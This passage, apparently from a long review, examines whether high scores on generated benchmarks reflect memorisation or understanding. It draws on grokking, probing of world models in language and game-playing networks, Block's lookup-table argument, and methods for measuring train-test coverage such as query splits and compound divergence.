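Developers now use generators to train language models as well as to test them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a generator can supply the right answer, and a checker rewards the attempts that reach it.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on exercises that apply several functions to a string. The models also had to learn which earlier result to use at each step. The researchers trained the models on short sequences of functions and tested them on longer or new ones.

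Reinforcement learning on whole sequences taught the models the individual functions about as well as practising each function directly did, and it also let them solve new combinations. If the researchers left a function out of this stage, practising it by itself was not enough, and the models needed sequences that used it. The best results came from supervised fine-tuning that covered every function, always as part of a sequence, followed by reinforcement learning mainly on combinations that the worked solutions had not included.

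Kong and colleagues explain this by what each method can reveal. With a single worked solution for each problem, a function nearly always appears in the same surroundings, and the model can fit the data without learning where one step ends and the next begins. In reinforcement learning, the model tries variations. Suppose that it takes a certain step in a share p of its attempts, and that this step raises its success rate by Δ. If r is the overall success rate, then among successful attempts the share that include the step is higher by

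p(1 − p)Δ / r.

For example, a model might take the step in 10% of attempts, and succeed in 50% of those and 10% of the others. Its overall success rate is 14%, and about 36% of its successful attempts include the step. Training on the successful attempts therefore makes the step more common. But if p is zero, the expression is zero too, so reinforcement learning cannot reward a step the model never tries. This is why the worked solutions need to cover every function.

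Reinforcement learning also makes coverage harder to measure. The model trains on its own attempts, so even a complete copy of the original dataset doesn't include everything the model learned from.

All these exercises used the same family of string functions in training and testing. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related risk. When developers generate data to resemble a benchmark and then test on that benchmark, the data may fit quirks of the benchmark that are absent from the wider subject.

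*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) tests models further from their training environment. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use software tools through generated tasks in simulated environments. This training substantially improved their scores on TAU-2 and BFCL, two existing benchmarks for agents that use tools. On many parts of these benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model matched a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The training also helped with mathematics and search questions. Skills learned in a generated world can therefore carry over to tests that the generator did not produce, although TAU-2 and BFCL test the same general skill as the training tasks.

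### From coloured shapes to photographs

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, set out to cover a small world as completely as possible and then test models outside it. They fine-tuned five models, which process both pictures and text, to say which of nine positions, such as "top left" or "center", an object is in.

The synthetic pictures showed one object on a black background. The test had six colours, four shapes, two sizes and 81 positions:

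6 × 4 × 2 × 81 = 3,888 pictures.

The training pictures showed plus signs in the six colours and the four shapes in white, in every size and position:

(6 + 4) × 2 × 81 = 1,620 pictures.

The researchers used 1,296 of these for training and the rest for validation. The split withholds some combinations from training, so the model might train on a red plus sign and a white square, then be tested on a red square.

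They also tested the models on photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on photographs, using either a balanced set of 1,296 examples or the full set of about 161,000.

| Model | Synthetic test, before and after synthetic training | Photographs, before and after synthetic training | Photographs, after balanced photo training | Photographs, after full photo training |
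|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% / 100% | 30% / 43% | 67% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% / 100% | 45% / 65% | 64% | 26% |
| Molmo | 62% / 96% | 37% / 58% | 45% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% / 99% | 39% / 60% | 61% | 20% |
| CLIP | 12% / 100% | 22% / 22% | 36% | 36% |

Four of the five models improved by 13 to 21 points on photographs that looked nothing like the training pictures. About 130 synthetic pictures were enough for most of this gain. Before training, the models confused certain positions, for example by calling objects in the middle row "top". The balanced training pictures corrected much of this.

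The synthetic scores were nevertheless a poor guide to how well the models would do on photographs. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision both reached 100% on the synthetic test, but one scored 43% on photographs and the other 65%. CLIP also reached 100% without improving on photographs. COCO photographs contain about seven objects on average, so the model must first find the right one. Adding three other objects to each synthetic picture raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs by 12 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 5.

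Rizzoli and colleagues conclude that balance and control matter more than the amount of data. The collapse after training on the full set of photographs is weak evidence for this. LLaVA-NeXT began to return empty answers and Molmo produced invalid ones, which suggests that the training had gone wrong, perhaps because the researchers kept the same settings for a dataset more than 100 times as large. The balanced photographs are a fairer comparison. Training on them worked about as well as training on the synthetic pictures for two models, much better for LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP, and worse for Molmo.

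Even moving from one simulated world to a richer one can lower a score sharply. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as a ball rolling through a brick. V-JEPA, a model that predicts what comes next in a video, had scored 98% on the simple scenes of the original IntPhys benchmark. On the new benchmark's realistic scenes with moving cameras, it scored 54%, while people scored 96% and guessing would give 50%. Leading language models of the time that could process video also scored close to 50%. The new scenes hide objects for longer, so some of V-JEPA's errors may come from its short memory rather than a failure to represent physical laws.

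### Problems with unpublished answers

However, evidence from the strongest current models suggests that the problem does not persist in them. Specialists supplied the 50 theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), and as far as they knew, nobody had made the answers public. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The answers are numbers or sequences of numbers that a model could not easily guess. With access to the web and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. Without the web, it and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

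Many of the problems are variations on published calculations. One involves calculating a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, based on an earlier paper that used five dimensions. To solve it, an agent must understand the earlier method, derive new equations and write a program to solve them numerically. Zhao and colleagues note that small changes to problems, such as altered symbols or an irrelevant phrase, greatly reduced the accuracy of earlier leading models, as in the mathematics test GSM-Symbolic. The physics problems differed from the published calculations in much more than wording, and the best agent still solved nearly all of them.

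Most agents performed only slightly worse without web access, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had probably memorised much of the physics literature. The training data may therefore have covered the methods without containing the answers. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers cannot rule out that a few answers leaked. The test included only problems that known techniques could solve, so it does not show how the agents would cope if they needed a new technique.

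Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test of this, because no training set can contain their undiscovered proofs, so recall alone is not enough to solve them. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved several important ones, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. They say that agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They suggest that the field also depends on choosing good questions and turning them into definite calculations, and both steps had already been done for their 50 problems.

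None of this determines what a score on a particular templated benchmark means. A model with private training data might answer 99% of questions about people moving between rooms. If it also solves unpublished physics problems, it is more plausible that it worked out the answers about rooms, but its accuracy on stories the benchmark doesn't cover is still unknown. Finding copies of the test in its training data would not reveal that accuracy either.

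## Does full coverage show that a model does not understand?

A perfect score on a fully covered test does not show whether a model recalled its training examples or learned the rule behind them.

A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose a researcher is undecided between two explanations of a perfect score. Either the model has learned the rule and is always right, or it is a lookup table that guesses whenever a question is new. If the test has m uncovered questions and each guess is right with probability g, the table gets them all right with probability g^m. A perfect score then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by

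1 / g^m.

If each question has six possible rooms as answers, ten uncovered questions give a factor of about 60 million. With no uncovered questions the factor is 1, so the score doesn't favour either explanation. Full coverage therefore gives no grounds for concluding that the model only memorised or that it understands.

### A machine with every answer on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table for conversation. A large team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of all its replies.

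Block compares a lookup-table machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of the player's own ability. Similarly, a lookup table for bAbI would pass on answers that the simulator had computed.

Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he called psychologism. In his view, Martians who thought quite differently from humans could still be intelligent, but a machine that only searches a list could not. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows this.

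The practical objection to Block's machine is its size. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. But the objection is reassuring for anyone who tests real programs, because no real program could pass an hour's open conversation by looking up stored replies.

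That reassurance does not apply to a small simulated world. SCAN has only 20,910 commands, so a complete table of commands and answers would fit in a file of a few megabytes. The two-hop world of Chang and colleagues has 50 tokens and 125,000 possible inputs. A short script could build Block's machine for either world.

bAbI's first task has too many stories for a complete table. But a table of its 120 sentences, together with the rule of using the latest one about the person in the question, would answer everything. This machine is part table and part rule, and the rule is about all that the task requires. Even proof that a model had learned it would therefore be modest evidence of understanding.

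Unlike a table of answers, a rule also covers cases that aren't listed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. A pupil who knows how to multiply can work it out, but no question inside the table would distinguish the pupil from the table.

### What could "understanding" mean?

Some people who ask whether a model understands its stories mean whether it answers correctly in new cases. A fully covered test contains no new cases, so researchers need other tests, perhaps ones that lengthen the stories or combine skills.

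Others use "understanding" to mean that the model keeps an internal record of the situation and updates it as the story goes on. *What's my model inside of?* (Tamari, 2023) counts mental simulation and learning a model of the world among the core capacities for human-like language understanding. A reader who pictures Mary in the kitchen with the milk can answer many different questions from the same picture.

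A stricter sense of "understand" requires structured representations, in which "Mary" is the same component whether she gives the milk or receives it. Lee and colleagues' hand-written solution had such representations, because it stored each fact as a combination of vectors for the things involved. But it could handle hardly any language beyond bAbI's sentences, so structure does not guarantee success outside bAbI.

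Whether memorising counts against understanding depends on what "understanding" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that memorised answers are compatible with representation if representation only means carrying information, but may rule it out if representation requires robust models of the world.

### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the argument for structured representations in 1988. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and they called this property systematicity. They proposed that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, each contributing roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. They thought a system without such structure was very unlikely to show the same pattern.

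In 1994, Hadley turned this into three levels that a researcher can test. The table illustrates them.

| Level | Sentences in training | New sentence the learner can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
| Quasi | the same, and "Jim knows that John loves Mary" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | "Sandra" only as the person loved, as in "John loves Sandra" | "Sandra loves John" |

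A model is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. It is quasi-systematic if it can also handle sentences inside other sentences, as long as each word has already appeared in its position in a simple sentence. It is strongly systematic if it can handle a word in a position where that word has never appeared, which Hadley considered closest to what people do.

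A model can pass a test that exactly repeats its training examples without reaching even the weak level. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) suspect that SCAN's random split requires only the weak level. They place the "jump" split at the strong level, except that it lacks nested sentences.

### Behaviour and representations

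Vegner and colleagues argue that many researchers who say they are answering Fodor and Pylyshyn test the wrong thing. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, while the benchmarks measure behaviour. How the two are connected depends on the test, and Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases.

- **The model behaves systematically, but the task does not require systematicity.** The result is then no evidence about its representations. Psychologists had this problem with a task meant to show that animals grasp the idea of "same". An animal that saw two red shapes had to choose a pair of blue shapes over a mixed pair. Some animals turned out to be responding to how varied the items were.
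- **The task does require it, and the model succeeds.** Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that the model has structured representations. Vegner and colleagues think researchers still need to look inside to confirm this. A model that succeeded without such representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.
- **The task requires it, and the model fails.** The model may lack structured representations, or have them and be unable to use them. Similarly, a young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but be too distracted to show it.

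A model with a perfect score on a fully covered test may have the representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, but the score is not evidence that it does.

Someone who only wants a robot to follow commands may not care about its representations, as long as it succeeds on enough new commands. Internal evidence matters most when the test has no new cases, because the model's behaviour then cannot show whether it understands.

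### A network that stopped memorising

The best-understood example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their clock had 113 positions, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

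The network had memorised its training questions after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on questions it had not trained on was still low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network added. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. For an input a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines these for the inputs a and b with school trigonometry:

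cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. With a single value of w, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for five values of w. These scores all equal 1 for the correct answer and largely cancel out for the others.

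The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the components of the network's output for those five values, its error fell by 70%, so the rest was noise. When they removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

They also found that the mechanism developed gradually during training, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Performance on new questions hardly changed over this period because the memorised answers were still interfering. Performance jumped as the network discarded those answers. For thousands of passes, the network had much of the right method but still failed on new questions, which is the third case of Vegner and colleagues.

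A researcher who tested the network only on its training questions would have missed this change, because the score would have been 100% both after 1,400 passes, when the network relied on memory, and after 14,000, when it calculated.

The network learned a separate set of sines and cosines for each number from 0 to 112, so it has none to use for a 114th symbol. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different method for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in another type of network, an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

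### More coverage can favour the rule

In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' network relied less on memorising when its training set contained more of the possible questions. With 10% or 20% of the questions, it had not learned to add after 40,000 passes through the training set. With 30% to 50%, it learned to add late in training, and with 60% or more, it learned to add at the same time as it learned the training questions.

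*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the size of the parameters each solution needs. Researchers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A network that memorises needs larger parameters for every additional example, while a network that has learned the rule can handle new examples without any change. Above some critical number of examples, the rule therefore incurs a smaller penalty than memorisation. In Block's terms, memory can substitute for intelligence, but a larger table requires larger parameters.

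To measure the parameters needed for memorising, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. The parameters needed for a given level of confidence grew with the number of examples in these networks, but not in networks that used the trigonometric method.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all 12,769 questions, then continued training it on only a small part of them. When that part was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 100% to nearly zero. They estimated this size at somewhat under 1,500 questions, or about 12% of the table.

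Full coverage can thus be a reason to expect a model to learn the rule, but only if the world is large enough. Varma and colleagues note that in a very small world, memorising even the complete set of examples may carry only a small penalty. Nanda and colleagues saw signs of this with a clock of 53 positions, which has only 2,809 questions. The network never learned to add under the original settings, but it did when they made the penalty five times as strong. With 401 positions, it generalised immediately.

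Addition also has an unusually compact rule. A network trained on Chang and colleagues' random tables must memorise the entries for each step, and can at best learn how to combine the steps. The theory is incomplete too, since grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks, which involve many skills at once, to be less clear-cut.

### Reading the state of a story from a network

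Unlike the stories in bAbI, modular addition has no changing situation to keep track of. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a record of such a situation in T5 and in BART, another pre-trained language model. They trained the models further to predict what came next in two kinds of text. In TextWorld, a simulator describes rooms and objects as a player explores them. In Alchemy, people wrote instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers.

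The researchers then froze each model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors and predicts a fact about the world. For example, if the player takes a key that was the only object in a chest, the probe should predict that the chest is now empty, even if the text doesn't mention it. In the table, "objects correct" is the share of objects, or pairs of objects, in TextWorld for which the probe predicted every fact correctly.

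| What the probe read | Objects correct | Whole situations correct |
|---|---|---|
| T5, pre-trained and trained on TextWorld | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, pre-trained only | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| A network trained only on TextWorld | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| A network with random parameters | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No network, always the most common state | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The random network is an important comparison because a probe might pick up clues from the words themselves. T5's large advantage over it suggests that T5 encoded some information about the situation. That advantage came mostly from pretraining, since the network trained only on data from the simulator did little better than the random one.

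The record was far from complete. Nearly 97% of objects were correct, but almost half of the whole situations contained at least one error. In Alchemy, the probe got 75.5% of beakers right but only 14.3% of whole situations. Assuming that nothing had changed gave the right answer for 62.7% of beakers and no whole situations.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that a model does not use to produce its answers. Vegner and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered properties that were irrelevant to the task, or that the researchers had distributed at random through the data. In another experiment they describe, a probe could read a task's hidden variables from a transformer, but the model did not use those variables on new combinations, and it failed on them.

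To answer this objection, researchers change the internal record and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of Alchemy texts that began with the same description of the beakers. One text ended with the first beaker being emptied, for example, and the other with the second being emptied. They took the model's vectors for the first text and replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the other text. If these vectors represent the beakers' contents, the model should continue as though both beakers were empty, a situation that neither text describes.

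With the mixed vectors, 75% of T5's next instructions made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the unmixed ones. For BART, the corresponding figures were 58%, 20% and 16%. The record therefore influences what the models write. The experiment does not show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in that record or from a failure to use it.

### A board that the network never saw

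The most detailed experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the data included no description of the board, colours or rules. On new games, the move the network ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

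To rule out memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%. They point out that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training. But the network receives only the moves, so it would still have had to identify two sequences as equivalent.

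A probe with one hidden layer identified the colour of each square from the network's internal vectors with an error of 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered these vectors until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Since no training game could have included these positions, recalling examples cannot explain the result.

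Simple linear probes had failed to find the colours, with errors above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, and the researchers could change a disc's recorded owner by adding a single vector. Linear probes could read the board once they used the right labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no record of the world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found similar representations of the board in them.

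But from about the middle of a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it uses a simpler method when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, so the two methods seem to operate together. A model may therefore use both a rule and a shortcut, even for a single prediction.

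### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Experiments on Othello change one disc at a time and do not show whether a model's predictions, taken together, describe a possible world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) treats the world as a finite set of states with fixed rules about which steps are possible from each. In a city, the states could be street corners and the steps could be turns. The paper proves that a model has recovered such a world if and only if every next-step prediction is exactly right.

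The word "exactly" matters because tests measure averages. If one predicted turn in 1,000 is impossible, a model scores 99.9%, but a map drawn from its predictions for a large city could contain many streets that do not exist. Two states may also allow the same next step and differ only later, so a test of single steps can easily miss the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the shortest sequence that separates two states has four steps, and others have up to 30.

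Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan to give valid turns from a starting point to a destination. According to Vegner and colleagues, it predicted next turns extremely well but had also learned impossible connections between streets. The share of valid routes dropped dramatically when the researchers forced it to take detours. Ordinary journeys had rarely exposed these false connections, and testing it on more such journeys would not have done so either.

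These results are compatible with the ones from Othello, because a model's record of the world can influence its predictions and still be wrong in places. If errors on different squares were independent, even a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time.

T5's inconsistent answers in Dyna-bAbI show the same weakness in a much smaller world, and researchers found the inconsistency without looking at the model's internal vectors.

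## How should coverage be measured, and what may then be claimed?

Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can measure it before they test any model. Anyone with the training and test files can proceed in six steps: list what the generator varies, choose the units to compare, count the overlap for each unit, run a lookup baseline, score covered and uncovered items separately, and change the generator's settings and test again.

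### List what the generator varies

For bAbI's first task, the list contains the people, places, verb phrases, order of the moves and person in the question. It should also contain whatever stays fixed, like the coin's position in CoinRun. In the bAbI task, the question always has the form "Where is Mary?", and its answer always depends on a single sentence.

The generator can do much of this record-keeping. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a dataset of about 239,000 generated questions, many of them about films, with matching database queries. Its generator has 443 rules, compared with 38 in the paper's reconstruction of SCAN, and records every rule it uses to build a question. With such a record, an author can easily count how often any two rules occur together. In Dyna-bAbI, Tamari and colleagues use a configuration file to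 set the events, forms of language, question types and story lengths, which make up most of the list.

### Choose the units

Research on text-to-SQL systems shows how much the choice of unit matters. These systems translate English questions into queries in SQL, a database language. The standard datasets treated each question and its query as one item and split the items at random into training and test sets. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" could therefore be in the test set while "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" was in the training set, although the two queries differ only in the course.

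In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting the data by query instead of by question. They replaced names and numbers with placeholders, grouped the questions that then had the same query, and put each group in a single set. To find out what the old question split measured, they also built a baseline that cannot write a new query. It picks a query template from the training data and fills the slots with words from the question.

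The table compares this baseline with a neural network that can copy words from the question. Coverage here is the score the baseline would get if it always picked the right template and filled it correctly.

| Dataset | Questions | Distinct queries | Coverage, question split | Baseline, question split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 4,570 | 211 | 100% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
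| ATIS (flights) | 5,280 | 947 | 69% | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 877 | 246 | 78% | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Scholar (publications) | 817 | 193 | 84% | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| Academic (publications) | 196 | 185 | 11% | 0% | 81% | 74% |

On Advising, the baseline did better than the network, but it scored zero on every query split because the template it needs is never in the training set. The network also scored zero on Advising's query split, where it produced some other query from the dataset in 675 of 705 cases. On ATIS and GeoQuery, it wrote some new queries correctly. Academic has almost one query per question, so its two splits are nearly the same, and the network scored about the same on both.

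Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains everything users might want to know, a question split shows whether a system can handle different ways of asking. It is poor evidence that the system can write new queries. They recommend reporting results on both the question split and the query split.

Other researchers count distinct queries differently. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also hides the names of tables and columns, so two queries with the same structure no longer count as different. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used similar masking, which reduced GeoQuery's 246 queries to 98 patterns. WikiSQL, a large generated collection, has 77,840 distinct queries but only 488 patterns, and one pattern accounts for more than half of the dataset. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes an even stricter test, in which the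 databases themselves are new.

### Count the overlap and run a lookup baseline

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test answers and test questions recur in the training data of three collections of factual questions. None of the collections contained exact duplicates, but 58% to 72% of test questions shared an answer with a training question. To find repeated questions, annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per collection with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. They found paraphrases for 28% to 34% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

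Lewis and colleagues then scored each group of questions separately. The table shows results for Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which looks up Wikipedia articles | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
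| T5 with 11 billion parameters, no articles | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, no articles | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

BART scored no better than the baseline overall, and its scores on the separate groups were also similar to the baseline's. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test, but they account for roughly four fifths of BART's correct answers and less than half of FiD's. However, scores fall from left to right for more than one reason. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer in the last group, so those questions may be harder for reasons other than being new.

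Synthetic data make both problems easier. A program can compare the simulator's records, so people don't have to judge paraphrases, and an author can match covered and uncovered items for story length and number of supporting facts. Chang and colleagues have released a program that computes k-coverage for inputs of a fixed length.

A thorough check would start with an exact-lookup baseline, then add nearest-neighbour and template-filling baselines. It would also include partial-input baselines, which reveal shortcuts that counting overlap would miss.

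### Score enough uncovered items

Suppose that a test has 1,000 items, of which 50 are uncovered, and that a model answers all the covered items and ten of the uncovered ones correctly. Its overall score is 96%, but its accuracy on uncovered items is only 20%. The standard error of that 20% is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057,

so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.057, or about 11 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If the answer is always one of six rooms, random guessing would score 17%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that guesses from one that can answer nearly a third of new questions.

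An author can reduce the margin of error on uncovered items by oversampling them. If 5% of the generator's output is uncovered, generating 20,000 examples and discarding the covered ones leaves about 1,000, which shrinks the margin at 20% accuracy to about 2.5 points. To estimate the score on the generator's ordinary output, the author can weight the accuracies on covered and uncovered items by their natural shares. If coverage at the chosen unit is complete, further sampling will not help, and the author has to withhold some configurations from training.

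In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. For a synthetic test, that population is usually whatever the same generator can produce. A million test items would make the margin of error for this population very small, but would give no information about accuracy on questions from other generators.

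The author should also check that the uncovered items are fair, meaning that the training data contains every fact they depend on, and that their distractors include the answers a model would give if it misread the command.

### Change the settings and measure the difference

The simplest further test changes one setting at a time, such as the number of people, the length of the stories or the form of the question. If accuracy falls, the author knows which change caused it. The cause is harder to identify when a test changes many settings at once, and two such tests are hard to compare without a measure of how far each differs from its training set.

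Keysers and colleagues provide such a measure. They call the individual rules of a generator atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. In a good test of compositional generalisation, atoms are about equally common in training and test, while compounds are as different as possible. Let p be the share of an item, either an atom or a compound, in the training set and q its share in the test set. The divergence is

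D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where the sum includes all the items. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than exactly how often.

A small example, adapted from their paper, has two question forms, "Who ...?" and "Did ...?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". The atoms are the forms and verbs, and the compounds are the four ways to pair a form with a verb. Each cell gives the share in training, then the share in the test.

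| Compound | Random split | Rare in training | Withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed ...? | 25% / 25% | 45% / 5% | 50% / 0% |
| Did ... produce ...? | 25% / 25% | 45% / 5% | 50% / 0% |
| Who produced ...? | 25% / 25% | 5% / 45% | 0% / 50% |
| Did ... direct ...? | 25% / 25% | 5% / 45% | 0% / 50% |
| Atom divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compound divergence | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |

Each form and each verb makes up half of its kind in every set, so the atom divergence is always zero. For the middle column, the compound divergence is

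1 − 2(0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) − 2(0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) = 1 − 0.125 − 0.722 = 0.153.

With α = 0.5, it would be 0.4. So a combination that makes up only 5% of the training set counts as largely familiar under the lower α.

Real compounds can be larger than pairs, and Keysers and colleagues weight them to avoid counting overlapping ones twice. To build a split, their program adds one example at a time to the training or test set, keeping both divergences as close as possible to chosen targets. Setting the highest target for compounds produces maximum compound divergence splits, the kind on which GECA did poorly.

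On random splits of CFQ, an LSTM and two kinds of transformer scored between 97% and 99%. On the maximum divergence splits they averaged between 15% and 19%, even though the training sets were the same size, about 96,000 questions. On SCAN their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across CFQ splits, accuracy was much more closely related to compound divergence than to the difference in length between training and test examples. Compound divergence also predicted accuracy well on SCAN.

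Compound divergence also shows that a split by query pattern can be less demanding than it appears. Keysers and colleagues split CFQ so that no query pattern in the test set appeared in training, much as Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had done. The split's compound divergence was only 0.008, compared with about 0.7 for the maximum divergence splits, so nearly every test pattern must have consisted of smaller combinations that were common in training.

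Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, found that pre-trained T5 models did almost perfectly on SCAN's "jump" split. On CFQ's maximum divergence splits, their best system reached only 42.1%, and it needed both the largest T5 and a simplified query format. This score was still more than double the previous best.

Two precautions apply to any such split. The first is to choose training settings on a random split, as Keysers and colleagues advise, because choosing them on examples that resemble the test leaks information about what is new in it. The second is to test on several splits, because scores can vary between them. Keysers and colleagues built three maximum divergence splits, and the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first, about twice their average for all three.

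### Is every test covered at some level?

A sceptic could object that coverage is subjective because it depends on the choice of unit. SCAN's training set covers every test, including "jump", if the unit is a single word, while bAbI's covers practically nothing if the unit is a whole story. People could therefore choose a loose unit to dismiss a high score or a strict one to defend it.

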